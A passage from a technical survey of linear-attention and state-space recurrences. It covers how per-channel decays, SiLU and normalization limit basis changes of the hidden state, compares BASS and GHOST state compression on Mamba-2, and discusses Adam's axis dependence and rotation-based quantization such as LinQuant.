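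Rotary positions also conflict with per-channel decay, because rotating a pair of channels does not commute with decaying them at different rates. Suppose a pair has decays 0.9 and 0.5 and rotates by 90 degrees per token, and every key and query is (1, 0) before rotation. A key at position 0 and a query at position 2 become (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and two steps of decay give a weight of −0.81. At positions 1 and 3, they become (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the weight is −0.25 even though the distance is the same.

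Qin, Shen and Zhong (2025), in *Elucidating the Design Space of Decay in Linear Attention*, therefore tested rotary positions only with scalar decays. The rotary positions helped little. With Mamba-2's decay formula, the loss was 2.529 without them and 2.531 with them. With the formula from gated linear attention, adding them raised the loss from 2.550 to 2.580. Leaving out rotary positions would free more of the key axis with little or no drop in performance.

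### Normalized keys and keys that depend on the decay

Designs that erase old values also depend on the length of the key. Hatamizadeh and colleagues explain that DeltaNet replaces exactly the value stored under a key when the key has length 1 and the erasure strength is 1. With a key of length 2, the same formula would multiply the old value by 1 − 4 = −3, tripling its size and changing its sign instead of erasing it. Normalizing the keys prevents this but, as explained earlier, rules out rescaling individual channels.

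Adding normalization to Yang and colleagues' layer would have a similar effect, even without erasure. The projections could no longer absorb a rescaling of one key channel, only a change of its sign, so the relative sizes of the rows would no longer be arbitrary.

To compare recurrences fairly, Lindqvist and Orvieto put all of them in the standard layer of Gated DeltaNet, which passes keys and queries through a convolution, SiLU and normalization. Their version of gated linear attention therefore has steps that the published one lacks. Because of SiLU, the only change of basis that any of their models allows is renumbering the key channels, whatever the decays. The name of an architecture is therefore not enough to tell which changes of basis a particular model allows.

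HGRN2 fixes the scale of each channel differently, by setting the key to 1 minus the decay (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024, *Gated Slot Attention for Efficient Linear-Time Sequence Modeling*). A channel with a decay of 0.9 keeps 90% of its old row and adds 10% of the new value, and one with a decay of 0.5 keeps half and adds half. If every token had the value 4, both would approach 4. Each row is therefore a running average of recent values, in the same units as the values. Doubling a row would require doubling its key without changing its decay, which is impossible because the decay determines the key.

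In Gated Slot Attention, Zhang and colleagues' own design, each head has 64 slots, and each slot keeps one running average of keys and another of values. The layer compares the query with the slots' keys and uses a softmax to decide how much to read from each slot. This softmax would prevent mixing the slots even if they all had the same decay.

### Comparing the designs

The table lists the changes of basis that each recurrence allows on the key axis, and which of these the rest of the layer rules out. It omits renumbering the coordinates, which is always possible if the decays and weights are reordered to match, and it assumes that no two separate decays are always equal.

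| Design | Decay | Key axis: recurrence alone | Value axis: recurrence alone | Further limits on the key axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | none | any invertible matrix | any invertible matrix | none if keys and queries are linear |
| RetNet | one per head, fixed | any invertible matrix | any invertible matrix | rotary positions: only a rotation and a rescaling within each pair |
| Mamba-2 | one per head, input-dependent | any invertible matrix | any invertible matrix | convolution and SiLU: only renumbering |
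| Gated linear attention, scalar gate | one per head, input-dependent | any invertible matrix | any invertible matrix | none if keys and queries are linear |
| Gated linear attention, as published | one per key channel, input-dependent | rescaling each channel | any invertible matrix | none |
| HGRN2 | one per key channel, input-dependent | rescaling each channel | any invertible matrix | key equals 1 minus decay: only renumbering |
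| Gated DeltaNet | one per head, input-dependent, with erasure | rotations and reflections | any invertible matrix | convolution and SiLU: only renumbering |
| Kimi Delta Attention | one per key channel, input-dependent, with erasure | sign flips | any invertible matrix | convolution and SiLU: only renumbering |

Released models use both kinds of decay. Nemotron-H (2025) has Mamba-2 layers and Qwen3.5 (2026) has Gated DeltaNet layers, so each of their recurrent heads has a single decay. Kimi Linear (2025) and RWKV-7 (2025) have a separate decay for each key channel.

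Recent designs also differ in whether they use one decay or many. Mamba-3 (2026) keeps a scalar decay and adds input-dependent rotations. Gated DeltaNet-2 sets both the decay and the strength of erasure separately for each key channel. The erasure gate would distinguish the key channels even if their decays were equal.

### What separate decays gain

Yang and colleagues compared several gates in models with 340 million parameters, trained on 7 billion tokens. Training perplexity was 23.21 without a gate, 16.55 with a fixed scalar decay, 15.56 with an input-dependent scalar decay and 14.77 with separate decays. The input-dependent scalar decay achieved about 88% of the reduction in loss (the logarithm of perplexity) that separate decays achieved.

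Comparisons between complete architectures are harder to interpret. On WikiText, Yang and colleagues measured a perplexity of 17.22 for gated linear attention and 18.64 for RetNet, both with 1.3 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues found the opposite order for models of the same size, with 17.6 for gated linear attention and 17.3 for RetNet. Their RetNet had twice the state size of their gated linear attention model, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the decay.

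Qin and colleagues ran a more controlled test by training the same network with different decays on about 10 billion tokens. Their largest models, with about 1.45 billion parameters, had these losses:

| Formula for the decay | One decay per head | One per key channel | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2 | 2.529 | 2.513 | 0.016 |
| Gated linear attention | 2.550 | 2.530 | 0.020 |
| HGRN2 | 2.541 | 2.526 | 0.015 |
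| LightNet, another linear attention design | 2.574 | 2.561 | 0.013 |
| Delta-style transitions, decays starting near 0.99 | 2.507 | 2.498 | 0.009 |

Separate decays gave a lower loss in every row, but the differences are small. Changing the formula made a larger difference, with losses ranging from 2.513 to 2.561 across the first four per-channel models. Average accuracy on eight tasks differed by at most 0.6 percentage points between the scalar and per-channel versions of those four models, and the scalar version of LightNet was slightly more accurate.

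Lindqvist and Orvieto also compare Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention, which differ mainly in how many decays they have. In language models with about 340 million parameters, WikiText perplexity was 27.2 for Gated DeltaNet and 25.9 for Kimi Delta Attention. Kimi Delta Attention has somewhat more parameters because it computes more decays.

These results suggest that separate decays help modestly with language modeling, but they don't show that each channel learns a different timescale. Qin and colleagues report that the best models had median decays of around 0.8 in each layer, so half of an input is gone after about three tokens. But a layer could have that median whether the channels in a head have very different decays or nearly the same one.

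### Two groups of channels in a copying task

Lindqvist and Orvieto looked at individual channels in models they trained to copy. Each model had a single recurrent layer with eight heads, each with 128 key channels and 128 value channels. The model read up to 4,096 random tokens and then had to reproduce them. During reproduction, the state was frozen and the model received the correct previous tokens.

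The next table gives the share of tokens predicted correctly at the full length of 4,096. A channel's half-life, calculated from its average log-decay, is the number of tokens after which half of an input is gone. For the last column, Lindqvist and Orvieto set every decay to 1 while the model read the source, without retraining the model.

| Model | Decay | Accuracy | Channels with a half-life under one token | Accuracy with decays set to 1 |
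|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | none | 91.4% | – | – |
| DeltaNet | none | 90.4% | – | – |
| Gated DeltaNet | one per head | 88.0% | 0% | 88.0% |
| Gated linear attention, scalar gate (H-GLA) | one per head | 83.7% | 0% | 83.7% |
| Gated linear attention, per-channel gate (D-GLA) | one per key channel | 66.8% | 30.7% | 58.4% |
| Kimi Delta Attention | one per key channel | 48.5% | 43.7% | 0.4% |

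The channels in the per-channel models split into two groups, although these models could have matched the scalar ones by making all their decays equal. On average, about 89 of the 128 channels per head in D-GLA and 72 in Kimi Delta Attention retained information for a long time. Almost all of these kept at least 95.8% of an input over 4,096 tokens. Most of the others lost nearly everything at each step, with a median decay of about 0.000007 in D-GLA and 0.00000001 in Kimi Delta Attention. Fewer than 0.4% of channels were in between.

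Lindqvist and Orvieto interpret this as a failure to learn retention, and the accuracies fit that explanation. If D-GLA could use only 89 of its 128 channels and otherwise did as well as linear attention, it would copy about 64% of the tokens correctly. The same estimate for Kimi Delta Attention, with 72 usable channels and DeltaNet as the reference, is 51%. Both estimates are close to the measured values.

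Setting all the decays to 1, so that the fast-forgetting channels no longer decayed, lowered the accuracy of D-GLA and almost completely disabled Kimi Delta Attention. The trained models evidently relied on those channels being nearly empty, perhaps because thousands of old writes would otherwise interfere with reading. A rotation that mixed those channels with the long-retention ones would also cause serious errors unless the transition matrix changed with it.

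This is evidence for two roles, but not for 128. Over the whole source, the decay curves of most slow channels differ by at most about 0.04. Mixing these channels would change the output of the recurrence very little, unless the model reads some of them with large opposite weights. Judged by decay alone, the 89 slow channels in an average D-GLA head nearly form a single block, which would have 3,916 free angles. SiLU still distinguishes these channels in this layer.

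The same split might not occur in language models. Copying random tokens requires keeping every token until the end, so intermediate timescales are of little use, but a wider range of timescales might help with ordinary text. Lindqvist and Orvieto also examined only one training run of each model, so the exact numbers of fast and slow channels could vary between runs.

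## Testing a trained model by rotating its state

Mamba-2's recurrence works equally well in every basis of the key axis, but the SiLU function before it acts on each native coordinate separately. To test whether a trained model uses its native coordinates for separate pieces of content, one can record its write and read vectors, rotate its whole state to check that the outputs stay the same, and then discard part of the state in several bases. If the content lines up with the native coordinates, discarding carefully chosen native coordinates should do less damage than discarding equally carefully chosen axes of a rotated state.

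### Recording the vectors and the state

The recording has to capture the write and read vectors after the convolution and SiLU, because these vectors enter the recurrence. The states are harder to record because fast implementations of Mamba-2 run the whole recurrence inside one GPU program, called a fused kernel, which returns the outputs but not the state at each step. According to Shang and colleagues, installing these kernels also disables the slower code path that recording tools rely on.

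They therefore record the input projection and the convolution, compute x_t, B_t, C_t and the step size Δ_t from them, and replay the recurrence outside the model. At the layers they checked, the relative difference between the replayed state and the state stored by the reference code was at most 2.2 × 10⁻⁶, which is small enough for rounding to explain. Without this comparison, an error in the replay, such as a missing activation function, could be mistaken for a property of the model.

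The heads in a group share B_t and C_t, so finding that coordinate 17 matters in all 80 heads of a layer is much weaker evidence than 80 independent findings would be.

### Rotating the whole state

Let Q be a 128-by-128 rotation. The test replaces B_t with QᵀB_t and C_t with QᵀC_t at every token, just before the recurrence, and compares the model's outputs with the original ones. Shang and colleagues ran this test with the rotation that their compression method chooses, and perplexity changed by 0.00%. In a separate program that generates text token by token, the next-token scores agreed to within 0.00026.

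This result follows from the algebra, since QQᵀ cancels between the read and write vectors. A pass confirms that the code applies the rotation in the right place and that all the coordinates share the same decay. It doesn't show whether content is aligned with individual coordinates, because a model whose coordinate 17 tracked only quotations would pass, and so would a model that spread every piece of content over all 128 coordinates.

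A failure is more informative than a pass, though errors from unequal decays only show up on texts of more than one token. Another useful check is to make the test fail on purpose by rotating only the write vectors. If the outputs still don't change, the inserted code isn't connected to the model.

The rotated model's outputs never match the original's exactly, because it computes different intermediate numbers and so rounds differently. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) handles a similar problem with a "noise twin", an unrotated copy of a network with a perturbation of about 10⁻⁷ added to its weights. Similarly, if rotating the state changes the outputs no more than a tiny random change to B_t and C_t does, rounding can explain the difference. The test should use 32-bit numbers, because the 16-bit formats in which models often run keep only two to four significant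 digits.

### Why discarding directions is the real test

The choice of basis matters once the test keeps only some of the directions. Suppose every write and read vector of a two-coordinate state is a multiple of (1, 1). Dropping either native coordinate halves every weight. After a 45-degree rotation, one coordinate holds the whole state, so dropping the other leaves the weights unchanged.

Suppose the model writes some content along (1, 0) and other content along (0, 1), and reads each with the same vector it used for writing. Dropping the second native coordinate deletes the second kind of content and leaves the first intact. If we keep only the diagonal direction instead, every combination of write and read vector gets a weight of 0.5, so both kinds of content remain but the model can no longer read one without the other. Native coordinates are therefore the better choice here, although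 they were the worse choice in the previous model.

### Half of a Mamba-2 state in different bases

Shang and colleagues made this comparison on the five released Mamba-2 models, from 130 million to 2.7 billion parameters. Their method, BASS, looks for directions that a model both writes to and reads from strongly. It runs the model on four sequences of 1,024 tokens and averages two matrices over all the tokens:

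W_c = average of B_t B_tᵀ,  W_o = average of C_t C_tᵀ.

It then writes W_c as L_c L_cᵀ and W_o as L_o L_oᵀ, and computes the singular value decomposition

L_oᵀ L_c = U Σ Vᵀ.

The numbers on the diagonal of Σ rank the directions, and the first r columns of L_c V span the subspace that BASS keeps. A direction that the model writes to but never reads has no effect on this ranking, however large the writes are. Control theorists call this procedure balanced truncation and can bound its error for time-invariant systems. Those bounds don't apply to Mamba-2, because its decays change from token to token, so BASS can only be judged there by its measured performance.

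The main competitor keeps native coordinates. Menezes and Kyrillidis (2026), in *GHOST*, give each coordinate a score that depends on the average of

(the coordinate's value in the state)² × (its entry in the read vector)².

This score is the squared error in a head's output caused by removing that coordinate alone, and GHOST removes the coordinates with the lowest scores. Scoring coordinates one at a time ignores how their contributions combine. If two coordinates always contribute 3 and −3 to an output, each has a high score, even though removing both would not change the output.

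The next table gives perplexity on WikiText-2 when each layer keeps 64 of its 128 directions. "Output score" is Shang and colleagues' own version of the GHOST criterion. The values in the last row are calculated from the percentages they report for random rotations.

| Directions kept | 130M | 370M | 780M | 1.3B | 2.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 128 | 25.21 | 17.97 | 14.78 | 12.39 | 10.93 |
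| Learned subspace (BASS) | 27.02 | 19.00 | 15.04 | 13.01 | 11.08 |
| Native, GHOST | 28.35 | 19.69 | 16.17 | 13.47 | 11.65 |
| Native, output score | 28.30 | 19.54 | 15.96 | 13.49 | 11.48 |
| Native, random | 39.23 | 28.21 | 26.20 | 18.38 | 14.02 |
| Random rotation | about 45 | about 42 | about 21,000 | about 16.3 | – |

Halving the state raises perplexity by an average of 0.8 points with BASS and 1.6 with GHOST, and BASS does better on all five models. On the 130M model, BASS raises perplexity by 7.2% on the short test sample and 6.8% on the full test file (95% confidence interval 6.5 to 7.2%). GHOST raises it by 12.5% on the short sample, so the choice of test text is unlikely to explain the gap.

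With a quarter of the state, perplexity rises by an average of 3.0 points for BASS and 111 for GHOST. This gap greatly overstates the disadvantage of native coordinates. Most of GHOST's average comes from the 370M model, where perplexity rises to 460. A simpler rule, which keeps the native coordinates with the largest average squared values, reaches 24.5 on the same model. Over the five models, it raises perplexity by an average of about 6.8 points, roughly twice as much as BASS.

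The advantage of the learned subspace also depends on the task. Shang and colleagues hid a five-digit number in a 512-token text and tested whether the models could reproduce it. With half the state, BASS kept 69% of the original accuracy and GHOST kept 67%, though GHOST was more accurate on the 370M and 780M models. The learned basis therefore clearly helps with predicting ordinary text but hardly helps with this kind of recall.

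Only a few layers seem to matter for the recall task. In the 130M model, cutting a single layer to 8 directions lowered accuracy by 67 percentage points in layer 4, 45 in layer 14 and 34 in layer 10, but by at most 5 in any other layer. An extended version of BASS gives more directions to layers whose rankings fall off slowly. With half the total state, it keeps 97% of the recall and raises perplexity by only 0.3 points. That improvement comes from dividing the directions differently between layers, so it isn't evidence about native axes. The differences between layers suggest testing alignment layer by layer, because an average could hide the few layers that store specific content.

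### Choosing directions on too little text

BASS learns its subspace from 4,096 tokens and can overfit them. Shang and colleagues measured this by learning the subspace from the same text they used to test the model. The degradation from halving the state fell from 7.2% to 3.5% for the 130M model, and from 5.1% to 1.0% for the 1.3B model. Overlap between the learning and test texts would therefore badly bias a comparison between a learned subspace and native coordinates. Their main results use separate texts.

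Different calibration texts also lead to different individual directions, even when the resulting perplexities are similar. Interpreting the third direction from one run as a component of the model would therefore be a mistake.

The length of the test text also affects the result. Removing half the state with BASS makes the 130M model 2.2% worse on texts of 16 tokens and 9.4% worse on texts of 2,048 tokens. With GHOST, the figures are 3.6% and 14.5%. Short texts require little memory, so tests on them understate the harm from discarding half of the model's memory.

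### Do the useful directions lie near the native axes?

Shang and colleagues also measured directly how well native coordinates can represent the 64-dimensional subspace that BASS keeps. For each of the 128 native axes, the squared length of the part inside this subspace is a number between 0 and 1, and these numbers add up to 64. If 64 native axes spanned the subspace, the 64 largest numbers would account for the entire sum. In the measurements, they account for 0.69 to 0.72 of it.

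For a randomly oriented subspace, the same calculation gives 0.55 instead of 0.5, because some axes happen to lie closer to it than others. The trained models are therefore about a third of the way from random orientation to complete alignment. The result is similar for 32-dimensional subspaces, where the share is 0.53 to 0.54, compared with 0.32 for a random subspace.

Shang and colleagues stress how far these numbers fall short of 1, and conclude that no selection of native coordinates can capture the useful subspace. That seems right, but the numbers are also well above the random level, so the trained models do treat the native axes differently from other directions. This may not take much. If some channels of B_t or C_t are nearly inactive, the subspace will avoid their axes, which raises the share even if the active channels have no individual meaning. (This is an inference. The published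 numbers don't distinguish between inactive channels and channels with separate jobs.)

A good score beats a random choice of coordinates in any basis, so GHOST's large advantage over random native coordinates is not in itself further evidence of alignment. Suppose all the writes and reads lie along one direction that has no special relation to the axes. Some of its 128 entries are larger than others by chance, and the largest 64 hold about 93% of its squared length. Selecting coordinates by score would therefore work well even without alignment.

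A fairer control would apply the same score to the axes of many randomly rotated states. If the native coordinates consistently did better than the rotated axes, the content would be aligned with the native coordinates. The controls Shang and colleagues publish include random rotations and random native coordinates, but none selects rotated axes by score.

### Random rotations against random native coordinates

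Random rotations do far worse than the subspace BASS learns. At 130M, perplexity is about 45 with a random rotation and 27 with BASS. This gap shows the value of learning the subspace from data, but it is not evidence about the native axes, because the random rotation was not learned from data.

Comparing a random rotation with random native coordinates is more relevant, because neither choice uses any data. Random native coordinates do better at 130M, 370M and 780M. When the 130M model keeps only a quarter of its state, they give a perplexity of 84.5, while a random rotation makes the model fail completely, with a perplexity of about 4 × 10²¹. On the 1.3B model, the rotation does better, with a perplexity of about 16.3 compared with 18.4 for native coordinates.

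These controls also vary widely between runs. When Shang and colleagues ran GHOST's released code with random native coordinates on the 130M model, perplexity was 47.5 instead of 39.2, slightly worse than with their random rotation. For random native coordinates on the 780M model, Menezes and Kyrillidis report a perplexity of 5,197, while Shang and colleagues found 26.2. The two papers calculate perplexity differently, but that can't plausibly explain a factor of 200. Apparently, one random half of the coordinates can leave this model usable while another destroys it, so the value of about 21,000 for a random rotation might also be an unlucky draw. It would take dozens of draws in each basis to tell whether native coordinates do better.

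If native coordinates do work better, SiLU could explain this even if individual coordinates have no meaning of their own. In any basis, keeping a random half of the directions halves the weight of every past token, averaged over many such choices. The bases can differ only in how far a single choice deviates from this average.

SiLU prevents large negative entries in B_t and C_t. If all the entries were positive or zero, dropping native coordinates could never increase a weight or change its sign. Dropping coordinates in a rotated basis could do either. Suppose one token writes (2, 0) and another reads with (0, 3), so the weight between them is zero. Dropping either native coordinate leaves it at zero. Keeping only the direction (1, 1) gives a weight of 3, and keeping only (1, −1) gives −3, so the model would read something it should have ignored.

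In 128 dimensions, the error for two perpendicular vectors is typically only about 4% of the product of their lengths. But a text contains many writes, and the errors may add up if the writes are similar. Shang and colleagues found that the writes are similar. In a typical head, a single direction carries 87 to 93% of the state's energy (its squared size), and this direction is close to the layer's average write vector, with a median cosine similarity of 0.88 to 0.95. A rotated subspace that misrepresents the average write vector would produce much the same error at every token.

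This explanation is an inference that neither paper has tested, and it doesn't account for the reversal at 1.3B. A test could keep the average write and read vectors in the subspace and choose only the remaining directions at random. If rotated directions then did as well as native ones, the earlier difference would have come from the averages, not from individual coordinates holding separate content.

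These conclusions all rest on a single preprint. The evidence that BASS beats selected native coordinates on perplexity is fairly secure for these five models, because the result holds at every size and the rerun of GHOST at 130M raises perplexity by about as much as originally published (3.14 points against 3.21). The evidence for alignment is weaker, since it rests on one summary measure and a few random draws that disagree. All five models also belong to one family, trained on texts of 2,048 tokens, and both the calibration and most of the tests used WikiText-2. Hybrid models such as Nemotron-H might behave differently.

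### Axes that come from the optimizer

Content could line up with the native axes even in a layer that has no SiLU and treats all directions alike, because the Adam optimizer depends on the choice of axes. Adam divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradients. Elhage and colleagues suspected that this causes the extreme coordinates in the residual stream, but they did not compare optimizers.

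Some of their models had built-in rotations. When all the layers shared one rotation, the extreme values remained in the axes in which the layers computed, but they almost disappeared even there when every connection to the stream had its own rotation. Elhage and colleagues infer that the layers produce the effect together, by sharing a set of axes. The effect may be weaker in an SSM, where only the write and read weights of a group of heads share the key axis.

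Later work has largely confirmed the suspicion about Adam. In the small model from the LessWrong post *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, training with Adam raised the kurtosis of the residual stream to more than 100 above that of a normal distribution, while training with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) left it about equal to that of a normal distribution. The SGD model needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss, but the difference in kurtosis isn't simply a result of it having learned less.

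Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, found the same pattern in GPT-2-style models. Kurtosis was about 3 with SGD, but 140 with Adam and 70 with RMSProp, which both scale each weight's update separately. They also built a version of Adam that rotates the gradients before it estimates their size. It still adapts its steps, but along axes unrelated to those in which the model stores its weights. Together with a change to the attention softmax, this lowered kurtosis from 1,657 to 3.1 without making the model worse. Changing the softmax alone did not remove the outliers. These results are strong evidence that the outliers come from the axes along which Adam adapts its steps.

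Adam adds a small constant, epsilon, to the estimate it divides by, and a larger epsilon makes the steps depend less on each weight's own gradients. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) reports that raising epsilon reduces the outliers, which fits this account. It reports that lowering the learning rate also reduces them.

However, an axis can stand out because of the optimizer without representing anything. Kaul and colleagues found that the same coordinates have extreme values whatever the input, and suspect that they are artefacts of training and don't correspond to any feature of the text. The LessWrong post mentions early evidence that learned features do line up with these coordinates, but gives no details.

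The closest parallel to a hidden state is the product of queries and keys in an attention head. As with C_tᵀB_s, rotating both vectors together leaves the product unchanged. Singh trained a small two-layer transformer on modular addition, along with a twin whose query and key weights had both been rotated in this way. The twins computed the same function at the start and saw the same data in the same order. After one step of Adam, their outputs differed about 10,000 times as much as those of the unrotated noise twin. By the end of training, the matrices that determine which tokens attend to which differed by 56%. With SGD, the rotated twins differed no more than the noise twins.

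Singh also tested a version of Adam that uses a single shared estimate for all the weights. With this version, the rotated twins stayed matched during training, as they had with SGD, so ordinary Adam depends on the axes because it keeps a separate estimate for each weight. Ordinary Adam is unaffected only by renumbering the axes or flipping their signs.

These experiments show that training with Adam depends on the axes, but they don't show that each axis ends up with its own content. The twins could learn different representations that are equally mixed.

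Some evidence suggests that the native axes of the weights help Adam. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) rotated the parameters of a transformer with 124 million parameters and found that Adam then trained it less well. Rotating all the parameters together did more harm than rotating each layer's parameters separately. *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) found a similar loss of performance in a GPT-2 model of about the same size. But these rotations mix weights with very different roles, whereas Elhage and colleagues rotated only the residual stream and saw no lasting harm. Rotating the key axis of an SSM is more like rotating the residual stream, so Adam might work equally well there.

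Designers can also create a preferred direction deliberately. Silverstein, Kunin and Shyam (2026), in *Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training*, added untrained biases to the queries and values of a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model. A key that points along the average query bias receives more attention whatever the query is, and in some heads this amplified recognizable classes of tokens. The direction of the bias can therefore be interpreted, but it is the only direction the design singles out in each head's key space.

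All of these optimizer experiments used networks without a recurrent state, mostly transformers, and Mamba-2 isn't well suited to repeating them. A fixed rotation between SiLU and the recurrence cancels in every product C_tᵀB_s, so it changes neither the outputs nor the gradients of the projection weights, and training would be the same apart from rounding. Rotating the weights before SiLU would change the function the model computes, so the rotated and unrotated models wouldn't start out equivalent. Measuring the kurtosis of B_t and C_t wouldn't isolate the optimizer's effect either, because SiLU alone makes their entries non-normal.

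The scalar-gated version of gated linear attention would allow a cleaner experiment. Its weights can absorb any rotation of the key axis, so Singh's twins would begin as the same function. One could train them with Adam and with SGD, then discard scored coordinates in native and rotated bases. This would show whether the optimizer alone can align a hidden state's content with its axes.

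## Choosing a basis on purpose: low-precision states and learned rotations

Many models run with numbers rounded to 8 or 4 bits, because shorter numbers take less memory and GPUs multiply them faster. This rounding, called quantization, acts on each coordinate separately, so two descriptions of a state that give the same outputs in exact arithmetic can give different outputs after rounding.

Rounding the state (10, 0.4) to whole numbers gives (10, 0). If we first rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the state becomes (6.79, 7.35), which rounds to (7, 7). Rotating back gives (9.90, 0). The read vector (1, 0) gives 10 without the rotation and 9.90 with it, although both results would be 10 if we didn't round.

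The rotation made the error slightly larger here because the grid stayed the same. In practice, the grid stretches to fit the largest entry. A 4-bit format might use the whole numbers from −7 to 7 times a scale. For the vector (10, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4), the scale is 10/7, or about 1.43, so all three small entries round to zero. A Hadamard rotation, which adds and subtracts all the coordinates with equal weights, turns this vector into (5.6, 4.8, 4.8, 4.8). The scale falls to 0.8, and rotating back after rounding recovers the original vector exactly. The recovery is exact only because the rotated entries happen to be multiples of 0.8, but a finer grid generally means smaller errors.

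The same rotation can also do harm by creating an outlier, as when it turns (5, 5, 5, 5) into (10, 0, 0, 0). Flipping the signs of randomly chosen coordinates before the rotation makes this less likely.

Quantization thus makes some axes better than others, even when all axes are equivalent for the recurrence. The best axes for rounding tend to be those in which no coordinate is much larger than the rest, so they spread content over many coordinates. Someone who wants to read coordinates individually would usually want content concentrated in a few of them instead.

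### Learning a basis that rounds well

Bento and Seabra train a rotation for this purpose in transformers. They add a smooth approximation of the largest rotated activation to the training loss, and let this term update only the rotation. The term depends on the axes, so it favors one basis among many in which the model computes the same function.

In 16-bit precision, LLaMA-2 7B had a perplexity of 4.08 both with and without the learned rotations. With weights rounded to 4 bits, its perplexity was 5.45 with the rotations and 13.22 without them. The measurement used only one passage of 2,048 tokens, and the rotations did not improve the model's accuracy on reasoning tasks. Still, the results show how differently two equivalent models can perform once their weights are rounded.

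### Seven ways to rewrite a recurrence before rounding

Tumma and colleagues developed LinQuant for the stage at which a model processes its prompt. It uses seven changes that leave a linear recurrence's outputs the same in exact arithmetic:

| Change | No decay | One decay per head | One decay per key channel | If the layer also erases (delta rule) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Rotate keys and queries | yes | yes | only within decay blocks, or inside a chunk | same limits |
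| 2. Rescale key channels, and queries inversely | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 3. Rotate values | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 4. Rescale value channels | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 5. Move a scalar decay between keys and values | nothing to move | yes | only if the channels share it | yes |
| 6. Move the shared part of per-channel decays | nothing to move | yes, same as 5 | yes | yes |
| 7. Move the write strength between keys and values | if the layer has one | if the layer has one | if the layer has one | yes, with an adjustment to the erasure |

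The first four change the axes or units of the state. Under the commuting rule, the first must preserve the decay blocks, which Tumma and colleagues call "common decay eigenspaces".

The last three don't change the state. Suppose the product of a value v and a key k fades by a factor of 0.25 before their chunk ends. The code can multiply v by 0.25, multiply k by 0.25, or multiply both by 0.5. The product is the same in each case, but the factors round differently.

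### Rotation helps when the whole head shares a decay

Tumma and colleagues compared recurrences by training networks that differed only in their recurrent layers. Each network had about 340 million parameters and was trained on 15 billion tokens. The table gives perplexity on WikiText-2 with keys, queries and values rounded to 4 bits. The rounding uses one scale for all the keys in a layer and a separate scale for each value channel.

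| Recurrence | Decay | Not rounded | Rounded | Keys and queries rotated | Keys and queries rescaled | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | none | 17.1 | 73.2 | 44.3 | 35.9 | 24.9 |
| DeltaNet | none | 15.7 | 24.5 | 18.8 | not allowed | – |
| Mamba-2 | one per head | 15.6 | 25.8 | 20.9 | 18.2 | 16.6 |
| Gated DeltaNet | one per head | 15.0 | 20.5 | 16.3 | not allowed | – |
| Gated linear attention | one per key channel | 15.1 | 32.4 | 35.3 | 20.6 | 21.5 |
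| Kimi Delta Attention | one per key channel | 14.5 | 28.7 | 29.7 | not allowed | – |

Rotation helps all four recurrences that have no decay or a single decay per head, and slightly harms the two with per-channel decay. The pattern is the same at 6 bits, but the differences are smaller. At 8 bits, rounding raises perplexity by less than 0.1 in every model here except linear attention, so rotation can improve the others only a little.

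In those two models, the rotation acts only on products inside a chunk and doesn't change the carried state, so the failures don't show that a rotated state would round badly under per-channel decay.

Gated linear attention benefits instead from rescaling, which its distinct decays still allow. Kimi Delta Attention allows neither change, and its perplexity stays high.

### Value channels already have their own scales

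Every recurrence allows rotation on the value axis, but rotation alone hardly helps in these models because of how the code multiplies matrices. Each value channel contributes to only one output channel, so the code can apply that channel's scale once, after summing. The code sums across key channels, so it can't factor their separate scales out of the sum.

When each value channel has its own scale, a large channel no longer makes the grid coarser for the small ones. Rescaling the values then has no effect, because the scales change by the same factors. Rotation can increase the rounding error by mixing large channels into small ones.

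Linear attention shows this most clearly. With 8-bit numbers, its perplexity is 19.5 when the state is stored in its native value axes and 22.9 when it is stored rotated. Undoing the rotation before storage brings it back to 19.5. In Mamba-2, the difference is only 0.02. Linear attention's native value axes are better for storage, probably because some channels consistently hold larger numbers than others. This advantage doesn't show that each channel has a separate meaning.

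In Qwen3.5, rescaling the value channels and applying the rotation each have little effect alone, but rescaling before the rotation removes most of the loss from rounding. Rescaling makes the channels similar in size, so large ones no longer overwhelm small ones when the rotation mixes them.

It also matters whether a model reads a rounded copy of its state or carries the rounded state forward. In a separate test with 8-bit numbers and one key scale per head, carrying the rounded state raised perplexity from 19.1 to 19.9 for linear attention and from 15.6 to 15.7 for Mamba-2. An error in the carried state passes into every later state and fades only if the model decays its state.

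### Results on released models

For large hybrid models, Tumma and colleagues rounded only the recurrent layers, to 8 bits, and chose the combination of changes that worked best on held-out text without slowing the recurrence.

| Model | Not rounded | Rounded | With LinQuant | Changes used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-H Base | 6.035 | 6.162 | 6.054 | 1–4 |
| Nemotron-H Reasoning | 8.429 | 8.723 | 8.471 | 1, 5 |
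| Qwen3.5-4B | 8.056 | 8.114 | 8.066 | 3, 4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6.983 | 7.029 | 6.990 | 3, 4 |
| Kimi Linear 48B | 5.519 | 5.551 | 5.530 | 3, 4 |

LinQuant removes 65 to 86% of the increase in perplexity caused by rounding, though that increase was at most 3.5% without it. Compared with standard 16-bit code, the recurrent computation runs up to 2.0 times as fast in Mamba-2 layers, 1.59 times in Gated DeltaNet and 1.34 times in Kimi Delta Attention. The whole model speeds up by less because it also has other layers.

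SSDi8, an earlier method for Mamba-2, carries the state in 8 bits, so it tests the key axis more directly. On an 8-billion-parameter Mamba-2 model with 4-bit weights, adding a key rotation to SSDi8 lowered perplexity from 7.62 to 7.46, and adding rescaling lowered it to 7.44. With the same 4-bit weights but unrounded activations, perplexity was 7.38.

Random sign flips before the Hadamard rotation improved the 1.3B model's perplexity from 10.88 to 10.86 but made no real difference at 8B. SiLU may explain the improvement, because it leaves most large entries of the write and read vectors positive. A plain Hadamard rotation adds these entries in one coordinate, as in the (5, 5, 5, 5) example.

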